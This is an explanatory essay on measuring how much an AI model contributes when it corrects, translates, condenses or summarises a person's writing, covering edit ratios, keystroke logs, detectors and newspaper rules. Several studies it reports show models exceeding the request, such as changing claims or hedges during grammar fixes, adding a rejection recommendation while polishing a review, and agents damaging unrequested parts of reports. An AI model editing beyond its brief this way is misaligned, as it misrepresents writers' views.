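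Adding sample corrections to the prompt restored some of the lost recall for most models. The researchers then had another model help refine the instructions. The version for Google's Gemini models lists what to fix, what to leave alone, and which punctuation changes are allowed. It also gives five examples, one of which needs no correction. With this prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached an F0.5 of 78.3 on a standard test of learners' writing, compared with 78.7 for the best single model trained specifically for the task. Its precision was 82%, up from about 53% with the plain request.

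Karpo and Chernodub also found that models made fewer changes per sentence when they received many sentences at once. Gemini 3.1 Pro left 34% of sentences untouched when it got them one at a time and 51% when it got 120 together. The researchers suspect that processing more text leaves a model less attention for stylistic changes, but they haven't tested this explanation. For the strongest models, about 15 sentences per request gave the best balance, and larger batches left more awkward phrasing in place. The test sentences were unrelated, so results might differ for a continuous essay.

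Goto and colleagues instead ask the same model for eight corrected versions and keep only the changes that recur in enough of them. A missing article has one obvious repair, so most versions will include it, but a sentence can be made smoother in many ways, so those changes will vary. For the small model Qwen3-8B, this voting raised precision on learners' writing from 55% to 74% but lowered recall from 63% to 54%. Anyone can try a rough form of this by running a request several times and distrusting the changes that appear only once. However, voting won't remove stylistic changes that a model makes every time.

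Developers who can train a model can also add sentences that are already correct to the training data, so that the model learns when to change nothing. When Staruch and colleagues did this, precision rose from 61% with only faulty sentences to 71% with the largest share of correct ones, and recall fell from 59% to 53%.

So a language model doesn't inevitably overcorrect, and a careful request in 2026 can do much better than the essay study might suggest. But even the best of these prompts produced changes that didn't match the annotators' in nearly one case out of five. The tests also don't weigh changes by importance, so a needless comma and a reversed conclusion can each count as one unnecessary edit.

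### Hedges, claims and longer documents

Yang and Wang (2026), in *Ranking Agreement Does Not Reveal Paragraph-Edit Agreement*, use a stricter test to identify edits to scientific papers that change only the presentation. An edit passes only if it keeps the same claims with the same strength and scope. It can't add, remove or change a hedge such as "may" or "suggests", turn an aim into an achievement, or add or remove a claim that something is new. Numbers, citations and evidence must also stay the same.

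In a pilot, none of 28 rewrites of whole papers passed. Some changed hedges, and some described intended work as completed. The researchers then switched to single paragraphs and told the model, GPT-6 Luna, to keep every hedge exactly as written, and 70.5% of these edits passed. The researchers had asked for versions that reviewers would find more convincing, which probably led the model to strengthen claims, so an ordinary polish might pass more often.

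The two results are consistent. If each edited paragraph has a 70.5% chance of passing, and the chances are independent, ten edited paragraphs will all pass only about 3% of the time. A long rewrite can therefore be faithful almost everywhere and still contain a changed claim.

Yang and Wang used one model to check the edits and a second to recheck a sample, and the two agreed on 87% of the rechecked items. One of the researchers examined 30 items that the first model had accepted and the second had rejected, and found that 13 were invalid. A second model is useful for finding suspicious changes, but its approval doesn't prove that a change is valid.

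Revision can also damage passages that the user never mentioned. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five research agents, systems that search the web and write long reports. When the agents revised their reports in response to feedback, they made over 90% of the requested changes but damaged 16–28% of the points that the report had previously covered, depending on the agent. Even when the feedback was about formatting, such as a request for bullet points, the agents weakened or removed 21% of these points on average.

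Repeated revision can undo earlier repairs. For one agent, Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, the share of all requested changes still in place fell from 90% after the first revision to 66% after the third. A detailed plan of edits helped, as did handing the revision to a separate model. For OpenAI's agent, using a separate model reduced the damage from a request for new content from 30% to 11%, but the citations still got worse.

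These agents were revising their own reports and could search for new material, so the percentages don't apply to a student's essay. The pattern probably does, because the document-editing tests by Laban and colleagues also produced few but severe errors, and the damage was worse in longer documents. Someone who asks for a change to one paragraph should therefore reread the others too.

### Sorting the changes

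This evidence suggests a way to check whether a model did more than correct or polish a text when that was all it was asked to do. The check requires the draft, the edited version and, if possible, the exact request.

1. **Compare the whole of both versions.** A word processor's compare function marks every insertion and deletion. Deletions deserve special attention, because a reader who sees only the smooth new version won't notice a missing "perhaps". (A later section explains how to turn the comparison into a number, the edit ratio.)
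2. **Put each change into one of five groups:** error, style, structure, hedge or claim. If a change fits several groups, use the one furthest down the table below.
3. **Compare the groups with the request.** A request to correct covers errors only. A request to polish also covers style, and a request to reorganise covers structure. None of them covers a changed hedge or claim.

Most of the examples in the table come from GPT-5 mini's grammar edits of two student essays, which Abdulhai and colleagues print in full. The last example comes from Claude Haiku's edit.

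| Type of change | How to recognise it | Example | Part of a correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | The draft breaks a rule of grammar, spelling or punctuation | "twenty first birthday" becomes "twenty-first birthday" | Yes |
| Style | The draft was correct, and the new version makes the same point in other words | "is cool" becomes "sounds appealing" | No, but part of a polish |
| Structure | Sentences or points move, merge or split | The opening now states the essay's overall verdict, which the student had saved for the end | Only if the writer asked for it |
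| Hedge | The writer sounds more or less certain than before | "they're proving" becomes "those trials suggest" | No |
| Claim | The text asserts something different, something new or something less | The perks and the cons change places | No |

A change of style can be hard to tell from a change of claim. One test is whether someone who disagrees with the draft's sentence would have the same reason to disagree with the new one. "Is cool" and "sounds appealing" pass easily, but another of GPT-5 mini's grammar edits fails. A student wrote that self-driving cars would help the environment because they "would be electric", and GPT-5 mini changed this to say what would follow if they were electric. Someone who doubts that the cars will be electric can dispute the first version but not the second. Whether this changes the hedge or the claim, it goes beyond correction.

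The softened verb in the table is arguably an improvement, because a trial in a few states doesn't prove much, but the change goes beyond correction. The student made a strong claim, and a teacher who is marking the student's judgement needs to see the original claim.

Sometimes an error can't be fixed without choosing a meaning. "Members could not agreed about costs" might become "could not agree", which means they tried and failed, or "had not agreed", which leaves open whether they tried. Only the writer knows which is right, so a careful human editor would ask. A model that picks one has made a small decision about content, but it's fair to count the change as a correction if the writer confirms it.

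A changed claim or hedge doesn't make the whole text the model's work or show that the writer did anything wrong. The student with the perks and the cons may have asked only for a grammar check and missed the reversal. That student should restore the original claim. If the student chooses to keep the new claim, calling the help "grammar correction" would be inaccurate under a rule that restricts help with ideas.

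## Judging translations and summaries

A grammar fix is fairly easy to compare with the draft because most of the writer's words are still there. A translation replaces nearly all of them, and a summary leaves most of them out. In both cases, a model can choose every word of the text even though all the ideas came from a person.

### Translating one's own writing

Suppose a doctor in Madrid writes a paper in Spanish and has a model translate it into English for a journal. The case for calling this assistance is that the argument is hers. A translator doesn't choose the points or their order. Each English sentence has to match a Spanish one, and anyone who reads both languages can show where it doesn't. An essay that a model writes from a one-line request has no original to check it against. *Value Over Language Model* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) takes the same view of a peer reviewer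 who works out her criticism in her own language and has a model translate it.

The case for calling a translation substantive generation is that the writer supplied almost none of the English wording. The model sets the tone, rhythm and formality, possibly to its own defaults. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026) suggests that a model revising a second-language writer's English steers it towards American norms, and translation could well have the same effect. A novelist should probably care about that, though a doctor may not.

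The writer may also be unable to check the result. Say one sentence in the doctor's paper is "El ensayo no demostró que el fármaco redujera el dolor" ("The trial did not show that the drug reduced pain"). A bad translation would be "The trial showed that the drug did not reduce pain." The wording is almost the same, but the bad translation turns a lack of proof into proof that the drug failed. A doctor who reads English well will catch the error, even if she writes English slowly, but one who doesn't will publish a finding she didn't make.

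### What human translators get credit for

Publishing dealt with part of this problem long before AI by crediting the translator for the words and the author for the content. In most countries a translator owns a copyright in the translation, separate from the author's copyright in the original, and the International Booker Prize splits its £50,000 equally between author and translator. The same division fits a machine translation of one's own work quite well.

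The comparison with human translation is weaker on responsibility. A human translator can ask the author what a sentence means, and the publisher can complain to the translator about mistakes. When a model translates, the writer has to answer for accuracy, but may be the person least able to judge it.

A writer who knows both languages can make a translation their own by checking and revising it. Milan Kundera found that the first French translation of his novel *The Joke* had made his plain Czech prose ornate. In the mid-1980s he went through the French versions of his Czech novels himself, and the revised editions carry a statement that they have the same authenticity as the originals. Other people had drafted most of the French sentences, but Kundera had checked each one against what he meant and either changed or kept it. A bilingual writer who checks a model's translation this way has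 a similar claim to the wording.

### Rules that don't mention translation

Amazon treats an AI translation as AI-generated, while the EU's marking rule exempts it. Many other rules are unclear. Some scientific conferences let peer reviewers use a model to polish a review but not to supply its content. Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) report in *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* that conferences take no explicit stand on translation, and argue that a polishing rule should permit it as long as the tool doesn't change the technical content much. That seems reasonable, but a reviewer who relied on it would be taking a risk.

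Some newspapers' rules may be stricter than their editors intended. Albergotti (2026) reports in *AI writing has already begun to appear on the opinion pages* that the *Washington Post* requires guest writers to confirm that a submission was "not created or manipulated with artificial intelligence or editing software". Read literally, this bars a column that its author wrote in Spanish and translated by machine, and it may also bar the use of a spellchecker. The *New York Times* prohibits AI in "developing and drafting" guest essays, but translating a finished draft arguably comes after both.

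At a university, how to judge AI translation depends on the course, as it does for grammar fixes. A chemistry student who translates her own lab report with AI has still shown whether she understands the reaction, but a student of English composition who does the same has skipped the exercise. Çelik (2026), in *AI policies are repeating every mistake of plagiarism policies*, objects to sorting AI use into permitted use and cheating, because for second-language writers the issue is learning. If so, a single university-wide rule will be wrong for at least one of these two courses.

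### How detectors treat translated text

A detector estimates from the finished text whether a model wrote or edited it. People who build and test detectors disagree on how to classify a translation. Pangram, a company that sells a widely used detector, lists translation under "light AI assistance", next to spelling fixes. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) counts any human text that has passed through a model as AI prose, however light the edit. The doctor's English paper is therefore lightly assisted under the first definition and AI prose under the second.

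Early detectors often mistook translations for AI writing. In *Testing of Detection Tools for AI-Generated Text* (2023), the tools correctly classified 96% of the texts that people had written in English. Accuracy fell by 20% on texts that people had written in other languages and a machine had translated into English. The languages included Czech, Latvian and Swedish, according to the survey *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024). *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) found that detectors generally caught translations less often than other machine-generated text, and questioned whether detectors should flag translations at all.

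Newer evidence suggests that false alarms have become rarer, at least for Pangram. Saha and colleagues knew of no public collection of peer reviews in other languages, so they took English reviews from 2017 or earlier, translated them into German, Chinese or Japanese with one program, and translated them back with another. The share that Pangram classified as fully AI-generated was as low as about 1%, and it was 4.5% for one pair of programs. Pangram flagged none of the original reviews. The test texts were machine-translated twice, so the rate for an ordinary one-way translation could be lower.

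A business that sells AI book translation got a similar result. *Translating With AI Does Not Trigger AI Detectors* reports that Pangram scored 495 of 500 samples from 100 translated books as human. The business had an obvious interest in that outcome, and books differ from peer reviews. Still, given both results, a "human" verdict doesn't rule out machine translation, and an "AI" verdict doesn't rule out that a person wrote a complete draft in another language.

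Correcting a machine translation may not improve its score on an AI detector. *Human vs Machine Translation Detection* (2026) cites earlier research on "translationese", the habits of style that mark a text as translated. A machine translation corrected by a person can have these habits in exaggerated form and can resemble machine translation more than a person's unaided translation does. The doctor could spend a day correcting her English version without improving its score. The record of her corrections would be much better evidence of her work.

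### False accusations against second-language writers

Detectors can also wrongly flag second-language writers who haven't translated anything. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 publicly available detectors on manuscripts that second-language academics had written between 2018 and 2022, nearly all before ChatGPT. One detector wrongly flagged every manuscript, and another flagged almost none.

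Park and colleagues then tested the same manuscripts after native-speaking editors had edited them. Editing raised the false positive rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25% to 32%, but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 17% to 8%. The manuscripts came from an editing company that employs one of the researchers, but it's hard to see how that would raise one detector's error rate and lower the other's. A writer who hires a human editor to avoid being mistaken for an AI could therefore become more or less likely to be flagged, depending on the detector.

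The 13 detectors didn't include Pangram, which reports no false positives on 91 essays by non-native writers from an earlier study of bias. The risk of a false accusation therefore depends heavily on which detector the accuser chose, and general claims about whether detectors are biased are of little use.

In a case from August 2026, Pangram scored a *Washington Post* column by Santiago Schnell, the provost of Dartmouth, as 100% AI-written. Schnell, who comes from Venezuela, told Albergotti that the essay rested on his own thinking and pointed to evidence that detectors are biased against non-native speakers. But he also said that he had used ChatGPT to check the grammar and "refine a few arguments". Bias can explain a false alarm about a text no model has touched, but it doesn't show how much ChatGPT changed this column. To judge that, an editor would need Schnell's draft from before he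 used ChatGPT.

### The doctor's paper

The model chose the English words in the doctor's paper, apart from any she corrected. She supplied all the content, except any claim the model introduced through a mistranslation she didn't catch, like the one about pain. She is responsible for the whole paper, including any such mistake.

For a journal that cares about findings, this is assistance, provided she can produce the Spanish draft and somebody competent has compared it with the English. A copy of the translation with her corrections marked would strengthen her position. If she moved the "not" back to where it belonged and replaced a few terms with the ones her specialty uses, she was choosing the wording and not merely accepting it. A copy with no corrections is harder to interpret, because the translation may have been good or she may not have read it.

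If her English is too weak for this, a bilingual colleague can do the check. She could also translate the English back into Spanish, preferably with a different program. Saha and colleagues switched programs because the same one might restore the original phrasing and hide changes made in the first translation. A back-translation would probably expose the misplaced "not", but it won't show that the English sounds pompous.

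The judgement changes if the Spanish original is only half a page of notes. The model has then written a paper as well as translated the notes, and the language of the notes doesn't affect that judgement.

### Why leaving things out counts as content

A summary can use only true sentences from the original and still give readers a different message. For example, a report might find that a new drug prevents a third of migraines and makes one patient in five vomit. A one-line summary has room for only one of these facts, and whoever picks it strongly influences whether readers want the drug, without adding any claims.

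For this reason, selection and emphasis count as contributions to content, as facts and arguments do. The software engineer Sophie Alpert makes a related point in *There are no lossless transformations of natural-language text* (2026), a policy on AI writing for colleagues. Alpert holds authors responsible for a text's structure and wording as well as its ideas, because structure and wording determine which ideas get emphasis.

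How much the model contributes depends on whose text it is and who decided what mattered. If a writer has a model condense her own article, she supplied all the content and can notice when an important point is missing. When the article is someone else's, the only work in summarising it is choosing what to include and how to word it. A student who is asked to summarise a chapter to show that he understood it, and has a model do it, has therefore handed over the whole exercise, even if the summary is accurate.

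The model has the most influence when nobody has told it what matters. If the prompt is "Summarise these thirty reports for the board", the model chooses which findings to include, which reports to ignore and whether to mention that two reports disagree. The person who asked may not have read any of the reports, and if so can't tell what is missing.

One remedy is to have someone who knows the original material check the summary. When the *Independent* planned a service of short AI-generated news summaries, it arranged for the journalists who had written the full articles to approve them, according to a March 2025 *Financial Times* report excerpted in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading*. The reporter knows which caveats took work to establish and will notice if one is missing.

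### What models get wrong in summaries

Models tend to make findings sound more general than they were. A typical fault is to turn "the treatment helped these patients" into "the treatment helps patients". *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. Most of the models produced summaries with broader conclusions than the originals, even when the request stressed accuracy. Three of them, including ChatGPT-4o, did so in 26–73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in human-written ones.

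Newer models have replaced all ten, so those rates may not apply to a summary made today. The error is still worth looking for, because it comes from leaving words out. Deleting a qualifier such as "in this hospital" or "among men over 60" shortens the text, as the user asked, but also widens the claim.

Models can add material too. Saha and colleagues give an example in which a model asked to polish a peer review returned a version with a recommendation to reject the paper and a request for further experiments, neither of which appears in the printed excerpt of the human review. The prompt had not explicitly told the model to preserve the content. Giving the model the paper under review also made additions more likely. They tested polishing, not summarising, but telling the model to add nothing and leaving out background material it doesn't need should help with summaries too.

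Software can measure how much a summary changes a text more easily than whether it keeps the right things. Pangram applied nine standard editing requests from Grammarly, a writing assistant, to 197 human-written texts and scored the results. "Fix any mistakes" scored as the lightest edit and "Summarize it" as a much more invasive one. That ranking is sensible, but a good summary and a misleading one of the same length might well get similar scores.

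### The *Financial Times* and the Harvard professor

The Harvard economist Ricardo Hausmann broke the *Financial Times*'s rules with an August 2026 column against Donald Trump's tariffs. Readers complained in the comments that AI had written it. Three days after publication, the newspaper stated in a note that AI "was used to condense a longer draft" before Hausmann submitted the column, and that its code prohibits AI "in the writing process". Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reproduces the note.

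The ideas in the column were plainly Hausmann's. *The Professor and the Plutocrat and AI* (Drezner, 2026) points out that the column built on more than 20 years of his work on what he calls "dark matter", the hidden returns on American investments abroad. Drezner calls the breach of the rules a clear ethical foul but finds its scope less clear. He quotes Ren LaForme of the journalism institute Poynter, who asked how shortening a whole column with AI differs from using it to tighten a sentence.

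Tofel doubts that the rule makes sense. Microsoft Word has suggested changes to people's sentences for years, and no newspaper punishes writers for accepting them. He would let writers condense for space without telling anyone and require disclosure only if the cuts alter the substance. Paul Gigot, the *Wall Street Journal*'s opinion editor, instead considers whether the piece reflects the author's original argument and whether the author has the standing to make it, according to Axios' *Stanley Druckenmiller makes AI writing a billionaire flex* (2026). Hausmann would easily meet both conditions.

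There is still a decent case for the ban. Spiers argues in *On The Wall Street Journal's A.I.-Written Op-ed* that op-ed contributors should do their own writing because readers will assume they have. A ban is also easier to apply than Tofel's distinction, which requires someone to know what the cuts removed. When a newspaper's own editor shortens a column, the writer can see the cuts and argue about them. Here the cuts came before submission, so an editor who received only the short version couldn't tell whether an important qualification had been removed.

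One commenter told Hausmann that he "should have just shared the prompt", as if he had written nothing else, but according to the paper he had written a longer draft. Condensing it had apparently changed the style so much that readers stopped giving him credit for the content. This harms the writer even where the rules allow condensing, though neither side says much about it.

Hausmann broke a clear rule, assuming he knew of it, and the paper was entitled to say so. But the rule is a poor guide to authorship, because it treats a shortened draft like a column that a model wrote from scratch. A more lenient paper could accept condensed columns if the writer also sent the longer draft. The editor could then compare the two and restore anything that mattered.

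### Cutting a column to 800 words

Suppose a columnist writes a 1,100-word draft arguing that the town library should stay open on Sundays. She writes that schoolchildren use it most, that the next library is nine miles away and that closing would save very little. She also admits that Sunday visits have fallen by a fifth. She asks a model to cut the draft to 800 words, and it drops the admission, perhaps because that sentence doesn't support her main argument.

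The words in the short version are all hers if the model only deleted sentences, but many aren't if it also rephrased. Every claim came from her, but she didn't decide to leave out the falling visits, which hurt her case, and the column is now more one-sided than her own view. She is responsible for that too, and when a councillor writes in about the visits, readers will think she hid the decline.

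A list of points that she wrote before the cut would be strong evidence of her authorship. If she wrote "keep the children, the nine miles, the savings and the drop in visits; lose the story about my grandmother", and the short version follows that list, then she chose the content and the model shortened it. A list written after she read the model's version shows only that she approved of the result. Her approval is still some evidence of authorship if she compared the two versions and put the drop in visits back.

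The list also has to account for most of what the finished text contains. In one test, Saha and colleagues had models expand the key points of human peer reviews into full reviews, and about 163 words of points became 679 words on average. A columnist who gave a model four bullet points and got back 800 words could truthfully say she chose the points, but she would still have to explain where the other 700 or so words came from.

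## Comparing the draft with the finished text

If a draft survives from before the model's changes, we can calculate how far the finished text is from it instead of guessing from the style. A student who pasted in a complete essay has such a draft, as does anyone whose word processor keeps old versions, but a columnist who gave the model only four bullet points does not. The available measures can give conflicting results for the same edit, so it matters which one a teacher or editor uses.

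### The edit ratio

The *edit ratio* is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, divided by the number of words in the longer text. Identical texts score 0. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (Shan, Lee and Hao, 2026) uses this ratio to measure how heavily a model has edited a document.

The committee draft has 13 words: "The committee have delayed the vote because members was not agree about costs." The grammar fix changes "have" to "has" and "was" to "did", so its edit ratio is 2 ÷ 13, or 0.15. The table gives the ratio for each operation and for a further change, deleting "not" from the corrected sentence. The ratios ignore capitals and punctuation.

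| Change | Edits | Words in longer text | Edit ratio | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting "not" after the grammar fix | 1 | 13 | 0.08 | Reverses it |
| Grammar fix | 2 | 13 | 0.15 | None |
| Summary | 11 | 13 | 0.85 | Loses the committee and the disagreement |
| Translation | 15 | 16 | 0.94 | Almost none |
| Rewrite | 13 | 13 | 1.00 | Small: the members disappear |

The rewrite, "Disagreement over costs has led the committee to postpone its vote", scores 1.00 even though it shares four words with the draft. The edit ratio has no operation for moving a word, and all four have moved. Keeping "the committee" and "vote" would take 15 edits, while substituting eleven words and deleting two takes 13. The translation scores slightly lower than the rewrite because "vote" happens to be the sixth word in both the draft and the translation.

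No threshold on this number can separate editing from writing, because one low enough to flag the missing "not" would also flag the grammar fix, and one high enough to allow the rewrite would allow everything. Shan and colleagues also assign a ratio of 1 to any text that a model generated from scratch, so a faithful rewrite of a person's own sentence can get the same ratio as a sentence the person had no part in.

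High ratios are common, too. Shan and colleagues had three openly available models edit human-written texts in response to 31 instructions, with a target ratio of 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A third of the requests specified 0.3, but only 12% of the 273,420 results scored 0.4 or less, and 52% fell between 0.6 and 0.8. Only one of the 31 instructions simply asked the model to fix errors, while the others asked for things like more humour, more detail or fewer words. Newer models may also keep closer to a target. Still, a writer who asked for "light" editing may have received a text with a ratio of 0.6, so measuring the ratio is more reliable than inferring it from the request.

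The edit ratio is more useful as an upper limit on how much of the wording the model contributed. If a 1,000-word essay has a ratio of 0.05 after editing, the model introduced at most 50 new words. A high ratio is harder to interpret. Moving the first 100 words of that essay to the end takes about 100 deletions and 100 insertions, a ratio of 0.2, although every word is still the writer's.

A word processor's compare function is enough for a rough calculation by hand. It usually shows a replaced word as a deletion and an insertion, which together should count as one edit.

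### Scope and intensity

A single number for a whole text also hides where the changes are. Bao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *MIXDETECT*, split it in two. *Editing scope*, Q, is the share of words affected by editing. *Editing intensity*, M, is the average size of the change at the affected words, from 0 to 1. Multiplying them gives the overall magnitude:

S = Q × M

Bao and colleagues measure editing intensity by matching the words of the edited text to words in the draft. They compare embeddings to find how similar each replacement is to the original word in context, and score the replacement as 1 minus that similarity. A word with no counterpart in the draft scores 1, so a close synonym scores much lower than a word that introduces a new idea.

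Suppose a model edits a 1,000-word essay in one of two ways:

- **Broad, light editing:** it swaps 400 words throughout the essay for near-synonyms, with an average intensity of 0.2. Then Q = 0.4, M = 0.2 and S = 0.08.
- **One rewritten paragraph:** it replaces all 100 words of a single paragraph, with an average intensity of 0.8. Then Q = 0.1, M = 0.8 and S = 0.08.

The magnitudes are equal, but a teacher should probably worry more about the rewritten paragraph, especially if it contains the thesis. The edit ratio would suggest the opposite, since it would be 0.4 for the synonyms and 0.1 for the paragraph. Anyone reporting S should therefore also report Q and M, or preferably calculate them for each paragraph.

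These measures have a serious gap: they ignore deletions, because Bao and colleagues score only the words that appear in the edited text. If a model deletes "not" from the corrected committee sentence, the other twelve words are unchanged, and both Q and S are 0. Both would also be 0 if a model cut the columnist's draft from 1,100 words to 800 by removing whole sentences. The edit ratio does count deletions, and for that cut it would be 300 ÷ 1,100, or 0.27.

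Bao and colleagues developed the scope and intensity measures for a detector, covered in the next section, that predicts both from the finished text alone. Someone who has the draft can calculate both directly and also count the deleted words.

### Logging who typed what

Some editors record every keystroke and paste, so they can show where each word came from. Jelson, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *NIRVANA*, built one with a version of ChatGPT inside it. They asked 77 US college students to write an argumentative essay about automation in roughly half an hour, using ChatGPT as much or as little as they liked. The editor tracked four numbers:

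- **HA:** words the student added
- **HD:** the student's own words that the student later deleted
- **GP:** words pasted from ChatGPT
- **GD:** pasted words that the student later deleted

The *Human Contribution Ratio* (HCR) is the share of the final words that the student typed:

HCR = (HA − HD) ÷ [(HA − HD) + (GP − GD)]

HCR fails badly for a student who uses ChatGPT as a proofreader. Suppose she types 400 words, has ChatGPT correct them, deletes her draft and pastes in the corrected version, which has 420 words. All of the final text was pasted, so her HCR is 0, the same as for a student who pasted in a generated essay.

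Jelson and colleagues therefore added the *Human Edit Ratio* (HER), the share of all additions and deletions that weren't pastes from ChatGPT:

HER = (HA + HD + GD) ÷ (HA + HD + GP + GD)

The proofreading student gets 800 ÷ 1,220, or 0.66, while the student who only pasted gets 0. The two ratios together divided the students into four groups:

| Group | Students | Mean HCR | Mean HER | Typical process |
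|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead Authors | 37 | 0.98 | 0.95 | Wrote nearly all of the text themselves |
| Collaborators | 15 | 0.53 | 0.62 | Mixed their own text with ChatGPT's |
| Drafters | 11 | 0.09 | 0.64 | Wrote a draft, then replaced it with ChatGPT's version |
| Vibe Writers | 14 | 0.01 | 0.06 | Pasted in an essay that ChatGPT had generated |

Most students had an HCR close to 0 or 1. Twenty-six of the Lead Authors had no ChatGPT text in their final essays. Lead Authors felt more ownership of their essays than Collaborators or Vibe Writers, and Vibe Writers finished fastest. The essays weren't graded and the model was the old GPT-3.5, so the group sizes are a poor guide to what students do in a real course. The difference between Drafters and Vibe Writers matters more, because a teacher who saw only the final essays could easily confuse them.

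A student who pastes in 400 generated words, deletes them and pastes in another 400 gets an HER of 400 ÷ 1,200, or 0.33, without typing a word. Jelson and colleagues reasonably count deletions as human work because deleting text shows a decision about what to keep, but a deletion can also mean that the student didn't like the first essay and asked for another.

Neither ratio measures where the ideas came from. One Lead Author had ChatGPT generate a complete essay and consulted it while typing a different one, and another took ideas from ChatGPT's reply to the assignment. A Drafter wrote three paragraphs, asked ChatGPT to elaborate, and replaced the draft with the expanded version, which included a new idea from ChatGPT. That student's ratios could be close to the proofreader's, but the log contains both the deleted draft and the pasted text, so a teacher can compare them and find the added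 idea.

### Matching sentences

Counting sentences comes closer to measuring content. *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 climate scientists who worked with a Gemini-based assistant on a report about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat northwards. The model wrote the first draft and people revised it. Gemini then matched each draft sentence to any final sentence on the same theme, and one of the researchers checked every match.

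*Retention* is the share of draft sentences with a match in the final text, and *intervention* is the share of final sentences without a match in the draft:

- **Retention:** 123 of 131 draft sentences, or 93.9%
- **Intervention:** 168 of 288 final sentences, or 58.3%

So the scientists kept nearly all of the draft's themes, and over half of the final sentences dealt with something the draft hadn't.

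A draft sentence counts as retained if its theme survives, even if the experts changed its claim, so 94% retention doesn't mean that they agreed with 94% of the draft. In one sentence, they replaced the claim that scientists had "achieved consensus" that the circulation was weakening with the claim that evidence suggests it "may have weakened". In another, they lowered the confidence in human causes from medium to low. Buck and colleagues consider these the two most consequential corrections in the report, yet both sentences count as retained.

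Intervention is also an imperfect measure of who chose the wording. Buck and colleagues credit the scientists with 58.3% of the final content, but the assistant generated about 80% of the revisions, often from detailed instructions. Many of the "new" sentences may therefore express a scientist's point in the assistant's words. By Gemini's own estimate, which the researchers treat as exploratory, AI supplied about a quarter of the revised content.

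The same measures work in the usual direction, when a model edits a person's draft. Low retention then means the writer's points are missing from the final text, and high intervention means the final text has points the draft lacked. The lists of unmatched sentences are more useful than the percentages. For the shortened library column, the list of lost sentences would include the one about falling Sunday visits. Matching by theme should also work for the Madrid doctor's paper, since a Spanish sentence and its English translation share a theme but few words.

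### Edit counts and effort

A writer who started from a model's text may argue that hard work made it theirs, and point to the number of changes as proof. Researchers have tested this kind of evidence for years in studies of *post-editing*, in which people correct machine translations. *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019) describes a form of the edit ratio as the most widely used indirect measure of effort, but also cites researchers who think time is a better measure.

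In *Comparing human perceptions of post-editing effort with post-editing operations*, Koponen (2012) distinguishes technical effort, which is the typing, from cognitive effort, which is finding the errors and planning the repairs. The time taken depends on both. She compared how much editing professional translators thought English-to-Spanish translations needed with the changes an editor actually made. She measured those changes by translation edit rate, which also counts moving words as an edit.

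In 37 cases, the translators thought that at least half of the text needed changing, but the edit rate was 0.33 or lower. These passages were about twice as long as ones with similar edit rates that the translators had judged easy, and more of their words had to move. In 35 other cases, the translators expected to change no more than a quarter, but the edit rate was at least 0.45. Many of those changes only corrected the form of a word. Koponen picked these cases because the translators' estimates disagreed with the edit rates, so they show that the two can differ in either direction, but not how often they do.

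Effort can also leave no trace in the text, as when an editor studies a sentence and rightly leaves it unchanged. In *Time Is Effort*, Vadehra, Saunders and colleagues (2025) timed eight professional editors as they corrected over 17,000 versions of sentences. Deciding whether a sentence needed correcting was among the biggest influences on how long they took.

The number of changes between a draft and the finished text partly reflects the editor's habits, so a heavily edited draft may just have gone to an editor who changes everything. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), experts in language technology and people trained in translation corrected the same machine translations, and the technologists' edit rate was more than 10 points higher. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) reports that human post-editors changed 52% of the segments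 they received, while the models it tested changed 87–99% of human drafts.

Some editing leaves the words unchanged. *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026) studied volunteers who edit AI-written narration of videos for blind viewers. A volunteer can keep every word but move the narration to a gap in the dialogue, or record it in their own voice, so the researchers score text, timing, playback and voice separately.

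Effort wouldn't settle authorship anyway. A copy editor can spend a whole day on someone else's chapter without becoming its author.

### Choosing a measure

| Question | Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| At most, how many of the words are new? | Edit ratio | Small changes that reverse a claim |
| Are the changes spread out or concentrated? | Scope and intensity, by paragraph | Deletions |
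| Who typed the final words? | Human Contribution Ratio | A draft that the writer replaced with a corrected version |
| Did the writer produce text that is no longer there? | Human Edit Ratio and the log | Ideas taken from the model |
| Which points did the editing add or remove? | Retention and intervention, with the unmatched sentences | Changed claims on the same theme |
| How much work did someone do? | Time spent, if a log recorded it | Work away from the screen |

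None of these measures can confirm that the finished text keeps the draft's meaning, so someone also has to read the changes. In a long essay, it makes sense to start with the paragraphs that have the highest edit ratios and the sentences without a match, and to sort the changes by type, as for a grammar fix.

Paragraphs with low ratios need a different check, because a missing "not" is easy to overlook among comma corrections. Searching both versions for negatives, numbers and words such as "may" and "some" takes a few minutes and catches many of the small changes that matter most. A course or publisher that insists on a numerical limit should use it to decide when the writer has to go through the changes with someone, and base the verdict on that conversation.

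## Estimating AI editing from the finished text alone

Often the teacher has only the finished essay, because the student typed over the draft or deleted the chat. A detector also works from the essay alone. It computes a score from the wording and compares it with a cut-off to choose a label. For years most detectors had two labels, human and AI. These suit an essay that a model generated from a one-line request, but neither fits a person's essay in which AI corrected only the commas.

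### Two labels for polished text

Saha and Feizi (2025), in *Almost AI, Almost Human*, tested twelve detectors on human writing polished by AI. Five models each polished 300 human-written texts, including emails, speeches and paper abstracts, to four degrees, from "extremely minor" to "major". Most of the detectors wrongly flagged 1–8% of the unpolished originals. After an extremely minor polish by Llama 2 7B, a small model that was old by then, ZeroGPT flagged 32% of the texts, Pangram 43% and GPTZero 65%.

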